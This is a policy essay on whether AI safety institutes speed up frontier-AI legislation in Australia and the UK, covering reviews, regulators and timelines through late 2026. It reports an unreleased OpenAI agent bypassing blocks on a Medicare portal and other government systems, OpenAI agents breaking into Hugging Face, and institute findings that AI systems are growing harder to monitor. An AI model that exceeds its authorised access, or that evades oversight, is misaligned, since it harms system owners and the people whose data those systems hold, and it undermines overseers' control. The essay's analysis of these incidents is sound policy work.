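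The proposal left open how to make the duties binding. Parliament could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to coordinate them, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended a single act in November 2024. Ministers did not reply until April 2026, and by then they preferred to keep reviewing and adapting existing laws, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

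### An institute and a plan, a week apart

Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps. It wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because it expected large productivity gains from AI and feared that broad regulation would reduce them.

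Before the election, the campaign Australians for AI Safety asked the next government for both an institute and a law. After moving to the backbench, Husic argued for a single act because amending laws one at a time would leave gaps.

On 25 November 2025, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, announced the institute. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* said it would "evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely actions" on risks. Charlton came closer than any other Australian minister to making the option-value argument. The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that he called the institute key to identifying where AI needed more regulation. But he presented it as a source of information for lawmakers, and didn't suggest that a future regulator would take over its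 staff or its relationships with developers.

A week later, on 2 December, the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and regulators instead of the guardrails. Ministers argued that most of these laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, already applied regardless of the technology a company used. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, allowed for "targeted laws where needed". The government also dropped a permanent expert advisory body that it had promised in the 2024 budget, which removed another possible source of independent advice.

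This reasoning only partly fits premise 1, because ministers mainly claimed that existing law was good enough, rather than that they needed to learn more before choosing. An institute could still have tested that claim by looking for dangers the law did not cover, but only if it was working soon after the plan appeared.

### The institute's first months

The institute was still recruiting in March 2026, and on 22 July Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as recent. It does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model by that date. Australia's main experience of such testing was still the two joint exercises of 2025.

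This record is thin but not unusual. The British taskforce had much more money and still took 13 months to publish its first test results. But option value depends on learning while waiting, and the Australian government learned little from its institute for at least the first half of 2026.

### Four systems and a public inbox

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model bypassed blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal and reached non-public files while researching public spending on medicines, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the model had obtained no personal details. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public.

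Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the agent accessed three other government systems. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. It did so by writing to a generic inbox that officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

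The institute had little chance of discovering the breach. It could test models that developers gave it, but this one was a prototype that OpenAI was still using internally. A larger institute would have had the same problem, because voluntary testing before release does not cover what a model does while its developer is training or studying it.

The inbox also suggests that the institute's relationship with OpenAI was of little use when the breach had to be reported. If the company's safety staff had been in regular contact with the institute, a phone call would have been the obvious way to report it. Published accounts do not establish whether they were in contact or whether anyone at OpenAI considered calling.

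Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said attackers with AI could exploit a security flaw in about ten hours, down from roughly two and a half years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If so, an inbox that officials check once a day is too slow for an urgent warning, even when a developer sends it promptly.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of how the government had prepared for and responded to the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, named the institute as a collaborator, along with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-defence agency) and Services Australia (which runs the portal). Under the terms, the review would also inform the AI Standards the government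 was already developing.

The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November, 47 days later, and accepted them all, but many commit it to less than that suggests. Recommendation 3 is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Recommendation 8 is for departments to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no new duty.

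Recommendation 4 is the most directly relevant to the institute's future relationships. Under it, the government would explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "limited use" rules. Under those rules, a company that asks the government's cyber agencies for help after a hack has some assurance that regulators will not use what it discloses against it. A similar rule for AI could work like NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, letting the institute hear about near misses while the regulator keeps its powers.

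The review also recommended that the institute work more closely with the cyber agencies, which suggests that someone thought the existing links were too weak. The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the institute analysed the agent's behaviour, helped draft the recommendations or only attended meetings.

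### Six duties and no bill yet

Albanese also announced a regulator on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that it would enforce safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout the development and deployment of their models;
2. identify and manage the serious risks of those models;
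3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The sixth duty could keep the law from quickly going out of date, which Winter and Bullock feared would happen to early AI laws. Officials could revise a technical standard without asking parliament to amend the act, if the act gave the revised standard legal force.

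The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not said how large they would be. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies were so wealthy that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wanted the people who run them to be criminally liable.

Some early coverage described the law as further along than it was. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, wrote that the government had established the regulator, and the headline on Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, announced that Australia had legislated the duties. It had done neither. Reports also differ on when it will:

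| Source | Expected timing of the bill |
|---|---|
| Reuters, as cited by Bot Mutiny | The government plans to introduce it in 2027 |
| Mills | Legislation expected in early 2027 |
| EconoTimes, 10 and 20 November | No date set |

These accounts are mostly compatible, since a government can aim for a year without choosing a date. Early 2027 looks optimistic. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that officials planned more consultation before anyone drafted the bill. According to So, the bill would also combine the frontier duties with renewable energy rules for data centres and copyright protections. Copyright is especially contentious because AI companies want easier access to Australian books and music for training, and a dispute over it could delay safety duties that hardly anyone opposes.

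Delay could end the bill, because bills that have not passed lapse when parliament dissolves, and the next federal election is due by May 2028. Labor also lacks a Senate majority, so it needs votes from another party. Australia has decided to exercise its option to regulate but has not yet done so.

### A narrower law than the one the government dropped

The new duties would apply to far fewer companies than the guardrails, but they would do more about the risks of frontier models:

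| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of advanced general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Companies test their systems and pass a formal assessment | Companies must also let independent evaluators in |
| Incidents | No separate duty to notify the government | Rapid notification |
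| People affected by AI decisions | Companies must inform them and let them challenge the outcome | Nothing specific |
| Enforcement | Left open | A new regulator with penalties |

A bank that used AI to reject loan applications would probably have had to follow the guardrails, but it would have no duties under the new scheme unless it also built frontier models. Other rules may give its customers some protection. Mills notes that privacy rules taking effect on 10 December 2026 will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in certain automated decisions. Fraser lists five other priorities that ministers published in July, including a digital duty of care, workplace safety, and rules for the government's own automated decisions. Several of these priorities were still plans or consultations.

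The option to regulate everyday AI has therefore fared differently from the option to regulate frontier AI. The Medicare breach showed that developers could lose control of an agent and be slow to report it, but it provided no new evidence about biased hiring software or unfair credit decisions. Researchers had studied those problems for years, and ministers have not revived the economy-wide guardrails to address them.

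### Where the institute would fit

Officials have described the institute as working alongside the regulator. According to Stanciuc, Marles said that new models should be independently tested and that the institute would do the testing in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) attributes the same plan to officials and adds that the institute sits within the industry department. The plan resembles South Korea's arrangement, except that a dedicated regulator would handle enforcement rather than a minister.

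The combination could give the institute much better access to models without giving it any powers. A developer that refused a test would be breaking a duty that the regulator could enforce. The institute's staff could keep working with the company's engineers while other officials handled any legal disputes.

The government has not made clear whether the two bodies could later merge, whether the act would give the institute a statutory footing, whether a company could choose a private evaluator instead of the institute, or whether the regulator would have to respond to a worrying test result. If companies could choose, they might avoid the institute whenever they expected it to be strict.

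Australia has already given the job of designing the rules mainly to officials at the centre of government, although they may consult the institute. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the AI Standards. Partly bypassing the institute matters because drafting standards may save a future regulator more time than building a large testing team, as the examples of the fertility and securities regulators suggest.

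The institute's place in the industry department could also become a problem. The department wants to attract AI investment, and OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney. Officials who are courting a company's investment may hesitate to publish a damaging test of its model. But Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and urged the country to attract computing power for training. She may be right that hosting such facilities gives a government more influence over developers.

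### Who would do the testing?

On its present budget, the Australian institute could not test many models. The British institute tested over 30 in its first 29 months, about one a month, and had more than 100 technical staff by the end. The Australian budget would pay for about ten people for four years. If they tested models at the same rate per person, they would test roughly one a year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI released three on a single day in September 2026.

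That estimate is crude, since the British team also did research and was smaller in its early years. The Australian institute could also use other countries' results and concentrate on dangers that matter particularly in Australia. But a duty to allow independent evaluation achieves little if nobody has time to do it. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to do this work and how the government would know they were capable.

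### Did the institute make the law come sooner?

The best evidence that the institute helped is that ministers could name a tester on the day they announced the duty. Without the institute, they would have had to promise another new body or rely on private evaluators. The institute also took part in the review, which finished quickly. But PM&C led the review, most of the agencies involved specialised in cybersecurity, and no published statement credits the institute with a particular finding or recommendation.

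The institute may still shorten the wait for a working regulator, but it would save almost no time if the testing team were small. Australia's Online Safety Act took 11 months from its introduction in February 2021 to the start of its main powers. If ministers introduced the AI bill in February 2027 and matched that pace, the new powers would begin in January 2028, 14 months after the announcement. If a small testing team started from nothing on the day of the announcement and took 13 months to produce its first results, as the British team did, it would be ready in December 2027, a month before the powers began.

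The institute would save more time if the regulator needed a large team. Britain took about three years to pass 100 technical staff, and at that pace Australia would get there in late 2029. The institute's head start could bring that forward by up to a year, but only if the government paid for a team that size, which it has not yet offered to do. The institute would also save more time if a new regulator found it harder to recruit than an institute that was already known and had some staff.

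### July came before September

Ministers had begun to change course before they knew about the breach, so it explains at most part of the change in policy. In July 2026, two months before OpenAI's email, the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. By then Albanese was speaking of a more interventionist approach, partly because of national security, and already had a bill in prospect. No published statement attributes this earlier change of course to the institute's work.

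The breach probably explains why the bill will now include a regulator and reporting duties for frontier developers. The five safety priorities that Fraser lists from July include neither. In November, ministers announced the duties alongside a review of the breach and repeatedly cited the breach as a reason for them. Because a bill was already planned, they could add the duties to it while the policy window was open. Some law would therefore probably have come without the breach, but it might have focused less on frontier AI.

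The sequence only weakly supports the substitution objection, that an institute gives ministers an excuse not to legislate. The government did drop the guardrails a week after announcing the institute, which may have made the decision easier to defend. But the guardrails were already in doubt by August 2025, when the Productivity Commission recommended a pause. And if the institute did reassure ministers, the effect lasted less than a year.

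### What did the delay cost?

The December 2025 decision almost certainly did not cause the breach. If a guardrails bill introduced that day had taken as long as the Online Safety Act, it would have taken effect at the end of October 2026, more than four months too late. Even a bill introduced when the new parliament first sat, on 22 July 2025, would have taken effect around 20 June 2026, two days after the agent entered the portal. Ministers would have had to move faster or introduce the bill before the 2025 election to have a law in force in time.

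It is also unclear whether the guardrails would have applied. They covered advanced general-purpose models, but parliament would have had to extend them to a prototype that a foreign company had not released in Australia. The new law may have the same gap. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed rules. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it is also unclear whether the portal breach broke any existing law.

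A reporting duty would have been more useful. OpenAI took roughly six to ten weeks to discover what its agent had done, and another two to six weeks to tell the government. Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. If AI developers had faced the same deadline, the government would have found out in August, although the deadline could not have made OpenAI discover the incident sooner. The original guardrails would not have achieved this without an additional duty to notify the government.

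Waiting therefore brought some benefit. The government learned that it needed prompt reports from developers and added a duty to provide them, which its 2024 proposal had lacked. This is the kind of improvement that option value is supposed to deliver. But the government learned this from an accident rather than from its institute, and the accident did little harm only because the agent happened to reach aggregated statistics instead of patients' records. Australia could also have learned the lesson without waiting, because the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

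The new duties will not bind anyone before 2028 unless parliament moves faster than it did on online safety. Until then, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian system may have to report the breach under a general cyber or privacy law, depending on what the agent accesses, but no rule written for frontier AI will set a deadline for reporting it.

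## The United Kingdom: three years of capacity and no statute

Australia announced a regulator for frontier AI when its institute was less than a year old. The UK institute has existed for three years and has over 100 technical staff, but no government has introduced a bill to give it a statutory footing or to make developers submit their models to it. In 2024, Labour planned to do both. Since then Britain has changed prime minister and abolished the department responsible for the plan.

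### A narrow bill

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement made at Bletchley with a statutory code requiring developers to share their test data with officials. That May, the Commons science committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Labour's manifesto then promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

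These promises concerned companies, and the institute's own status became part of the plan only after Labour won the election. In August 2024 the Financial Times reported that Kyle had told technology executives to expect a bill that would make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that works at some distance from ministers. He reportedly assured them that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs could add other measures. In November he said publicly that the law would come within a year.

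The government's proposals have offered very different things:

| Proposal | Legal existence for the institute | Independence from ministers | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's Speech, July 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Requirements" on the most powerful models, but no bill |
| Kyle's narrow bill, autumn 2024 | Probably | Some, as an arm's-length body | Binding commitments and a duty to submit models |
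| Reply to the science committee, winter 2024–25 | Yes | Not specified | Left to a consultation |
| "Comprehensive" bill, June 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Cyber bill clause, October 2026 | No | No | Inspection and testing, for cyber risks |
| Burnham's four principles, November 2026 | No | No | None in British law |

Only Kyle's narrow bill combined all three properties, though this is partly guesswork because he never published a draft. Nobody outside government can tell who would have penalised a developer that refused to hand over a model. An arm's-length body is also less independent than it sounds, since ministers usually appoint its board and set its budget.

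### From narrow to comprehensive

Ministers meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that it would not appear before the summer, because the government wanted to align itself with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain also joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. But a senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals" for the law, so the government had already been slow before President Trump took office in January.

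In June 2025 the Guardian reported a longer delay. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, which was close to the Christmas tree bill he had promised to avoid. It would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, likely to begin around May 2026. He was under pressure over copyright because the House of Lords had repeatedly amended a separate data bill to protect writers and musicians whose work AI companies used for training.

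Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. By then ministers had told Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, which made it less clear what a comprehensive bill would be for. Some MPs kept pressing the issue. Parallel Parliament (2025) records a debate that December in which Iqbal Mohamed pointed out that regulators could audit services provided by people but could not enforce the same rules when an AI tool provided them.

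The King's Speech of May 2026 opened the session in which the comprehensive bill was due. Six months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026. On 20 July, Narayan became a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with a seat at Cabinet meetings. Moving the institute did not require an act of Parliament, because no act had established it.

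### The human rights committee's regulator

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed a 14-month inquiry with over 70 written submissions. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions. It also objected that developers could pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that used their systems, even though developers were often better placed to prevent harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties of due diligence for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

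This regulator would exist in law and have powers over companies, but it would inherit little from the institute. The committee's examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, face recognition in public places, and software that flags workers for discipline. The institute's cyber ranges would not help it decide whether a prison's risk score discriminates against Black prisoners. A regulator for these harms would need discrimination lawyers and data-protection specialists more than people who can test a model for hacking ability.

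Whether premise 2 holds, that an institute builds what a regulator would need, therefore depends on what kind of regulator Parliament creates. Politicians have not settled this, partly because they mean different things by AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

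### A clause in the cyber bill

In October the government took a less visible route. On the 12th it published a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health.

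Accounts of the amendment differ in emphasis. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation (rules ministers make under powers in an act). Smith describes a much broader measure, under which the government could also require developers to test their own models, and politicians could impose sanctions on those that refused.

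Both descriptions can be right if the clause gives ministers a wide power for a limited purpose and leaves its use to later rules. The main actors would then have these roles:

| Who | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Make the detailed rules and decide how far inspection and testing go |
| Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for data centres | Enforce the bill's security duties and designate critical suppliers |
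| Developers | Submit to inspection and test their models when required |
| The UK institute | No power of its own, though it could run tests for whoever holds the powers |

A developer could come under the bill if it were designated a critical supplier. The category covers companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith explains that if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could fall into this category, wherever the developer was based.

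The clause is the closest Britain has come to exercising its option to regulate frontier AI. In one respect it resembles the dormant powers that premise 6 overlooks. But it would not give the institute legal existence or independence, and the powers would cover only part of the danger, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen might pose no cyber risk. A developer might also escape designation if it used a model only internally, as OpenAI was doing with the prototype that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

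Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left a single day, 26 October, as probably the only real chance to examine it. The debate about powers was rushed despite the institute's three years of preparation. The bill had not passed by the end of November. It would also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but an AI developer would have to meet it only if the bill covered that developer.

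### Ten gaps, and what more capacity could close

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long-term inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Staff from the institute appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

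Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the British framework. They offer a way to test whether Britain lacks capacity or law. Suppose ministers doubled the institute's budget but passed no legislation:

| Gap the committee found | Would a larger institute close it? |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | No, though its evidence could inform them |
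| No statutory access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, for developers that cooperate |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | No, though it could research better controls |
| No proof of safety before release | No, though it could assess what developers volunteer |
| No compulsory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | No |
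| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No, though it could measure what open models can do |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

A larger institute would partly close one of the gaps and leave the others open. It would still be useful, because several of the missing laws would work badly without its expertise. For example, a duty to prove that a model is safe achieves little if officials can't judge the proof. The committee said that the government must protect and strengthen both voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent. It reportedly wants a separate regulator to hold the new powers.

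The committee also proposed five complementary approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. These are sensible as a long-term strategy, but a government that put everything except the convention into one bill would recreate Kyle's Christmas tree bill. Statutory access and compulsory incident reporting could go into a short bill of their own, since neither would require Parliament to settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.

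Emergency powers would be harder to separate from wider questions. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers called in September for powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The unsolved half is British firms' reliance on foreign technology, which would make ministers hesitate to use such a power.

### The letter of 29 November

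On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. The next day he read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the MPs who chair other select committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace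 human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

The letter also shows how little an institute without powers can learn about the danger it describes. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside companies, before any release, and the institute's researchers are not told how the companies train their leading models. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. The directors could warn that development was speeding up, but they had no right to inspect the work causing it.

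Burnham told the MPs that he was "drawing that line in the sand" and set out four principles. People must be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

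The second and third principles match gaps that the business committee wanted Parliament to close by law. Burnham offered them as the basis for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill. The announcement also mentioned £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

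Six days later, Reynolds rejected compulsory testing because Britain might lose access to frontier models. So in early December the government accepted that the risks might be severe and was spending more on them, but it still relied on developers' consent for access to their models.

### Was capacity ever the obstacle?

In late 2024, when ministers were planning the narrow bill, the institute and its American counterpart were already testing models before release. The bill's main duty would have been to submit models to the institute. A shortage of testers was not among the reported reasons for the bill's delay.

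Other countries show no sign that capacity makes legislation more likely. The EU agreed its AI Act before it had an AI Office, and South Korea passed its act and Australia announced its regulator when their institutes had hardly begun. Four cases can't prove much, and a government may spend more on an institute because it is reluctant to regulate. But if a lack of expertise usually stopped governments from legislating, Britain should have been among the first to do so.

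Defenders of the option-value argument can answer that an institute only has to shorten the lead time, not cause legislation. That is fair, but it means the institute's size and quality are no evidence for premise 5, that the state will act in time. Ministers who cite the institute as proof that they are preparing to regulate assume a link between capacity and legislation that the British record does not support.

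### Four other explanations

Relations with the United States explain the first delay well. In February 2025, the Guardian's sources named the Trump administration as the reason. That September the two governments signed a technology partnership that came with promises of large American investments in Britain, which gave ministers more to lose. Holding off on legislation did not keep the relationship smooth, however. Washington paused the partnership in December 2025 over trade disputes, and in September 2026 the institute lost its early access to new models because Washington had asked to test them first.

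American politics has since moved towards regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and has a Republican sponsor. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A British law on testing should become easier to pass in 2027 if fear of offending Washington was the main obstacle. If ministers still refuse, another explanation will look more likely.

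Much of the delay after June 2025 came from widening the bill, because a safety bill tied to copyright has to wait for the copyright dispute to be settled. But ministers chose to combine the two, and could have introduced the narrow bill separately, as they later did with the clause on cyber risks. Their choice may partly have been a sign that frontier safety had become less urgent to them.

Changes of government are a weaker explanation. New ministers need time to learn the subject, and the merger of departments in July 2026 must have distracted officials. But Labour has governed with a large majority since July 2024, and Narayan kept responsibility for AI when Burnham took over. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed that continuity and expected its evidence to remain useful to him. Burnham has also made AI more prominent in government, which should have helped a bill if he had wanted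 one.

Ministers' main argument now is that British law cannot bind foreign developers. The business committee partly accepted this, noting that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach. But ministers wrote the cyber bill clause to cover foreign developers, and they have not explained why an order to submit a model for testing would be different.

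Smith cites GovAI research that helps to judge the risk of losing access. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK, which has no frontier AI law, and 11 percent in the EU. If the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, a similar British law would affect another 4 releases in every 100. The true effect is probably smaller, because the EU's data-protection and competition rules have also delayed products. However, these percentages count every release equally, and a long wait for the best model could do more harm than losing several minor ones.

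The American explanation fits early 2025 best, the widening of the bill best explains the following year, and the argument about foreign developers has been the main one since. Better tests could not have removed any of these obstacles. At most, they might have persuaded ministers that the danger justified a quarrel with Washington or the loss of a few products.

### Are the institute's findings driving the demand for a law?

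Burnham gave the institute some of the credit for his change of position, telling the Liaison Committee that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute" as well as from conversations with other leaders and AI companies. He praised Sunak for founding it. He also asked the institute to publish its letter, and more evidence followed within days. Besides the Zero Energy result, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. Developers often use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, so their weakening makes it harder to stop an agent before it does damage.

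But the change had begun before the letter. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the directors sent their letter. He told MPs that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. He also cited an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers had probably used AI tools, and said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

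MPs have demanded legislation more in response to incidents and whistleblowers than to test results. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The business committee opened its inquiry after resignations and warnings by former employees. The institute's work made these worries more credible, but most would have reached Parliament without it.

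In the terms of the worked example, the institute has probably raised the chance that the British state notices a severe risk. It has not yet shown that it raises the chance of ministers passing a law in response. Burnham first responded with a Cabinet committee, more money and a diplomatic campaign, and offered the institute's services to companies willing to use them. That offer gives some support to the substitution objection, since a voluntary evaluation took the place of a duty. But in 2024 the institute made it easier to propose a duty to submit models, because there was already a body to receive them.

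Burnham has also given the institute the task of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. If developers come to follow them, a future regulator could save time by adopting rules that companies already know, as Britain's fertility regulator did in 1991.

### The calendar

If ministers had introduced the narrow bill by Christmas 2024 and it had taken 13 months to pass, as the digital markets bill did, it would have become law in January 2026. Enforcement would have begun in June 2027, after the usual 17 months. Even if preparation had taken only nine months, as it did for the fertility regulator, the duty to submit models would have begun in October 2026, just after the White House asked developers in September to keep their new models from the institute. A short bill might have passed faster, but introducing it on time would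 probably not have been enough to protect the institute's access.

A bill introduced in February 2027 and passed at the same speed would become law in March 2028. After 17 months of preparation, enforcement would begin in August 2029, the month by which Britain must hold its next general election. If the institute's standards cut the preparation to nine months, enforcement could begin in December 2028.
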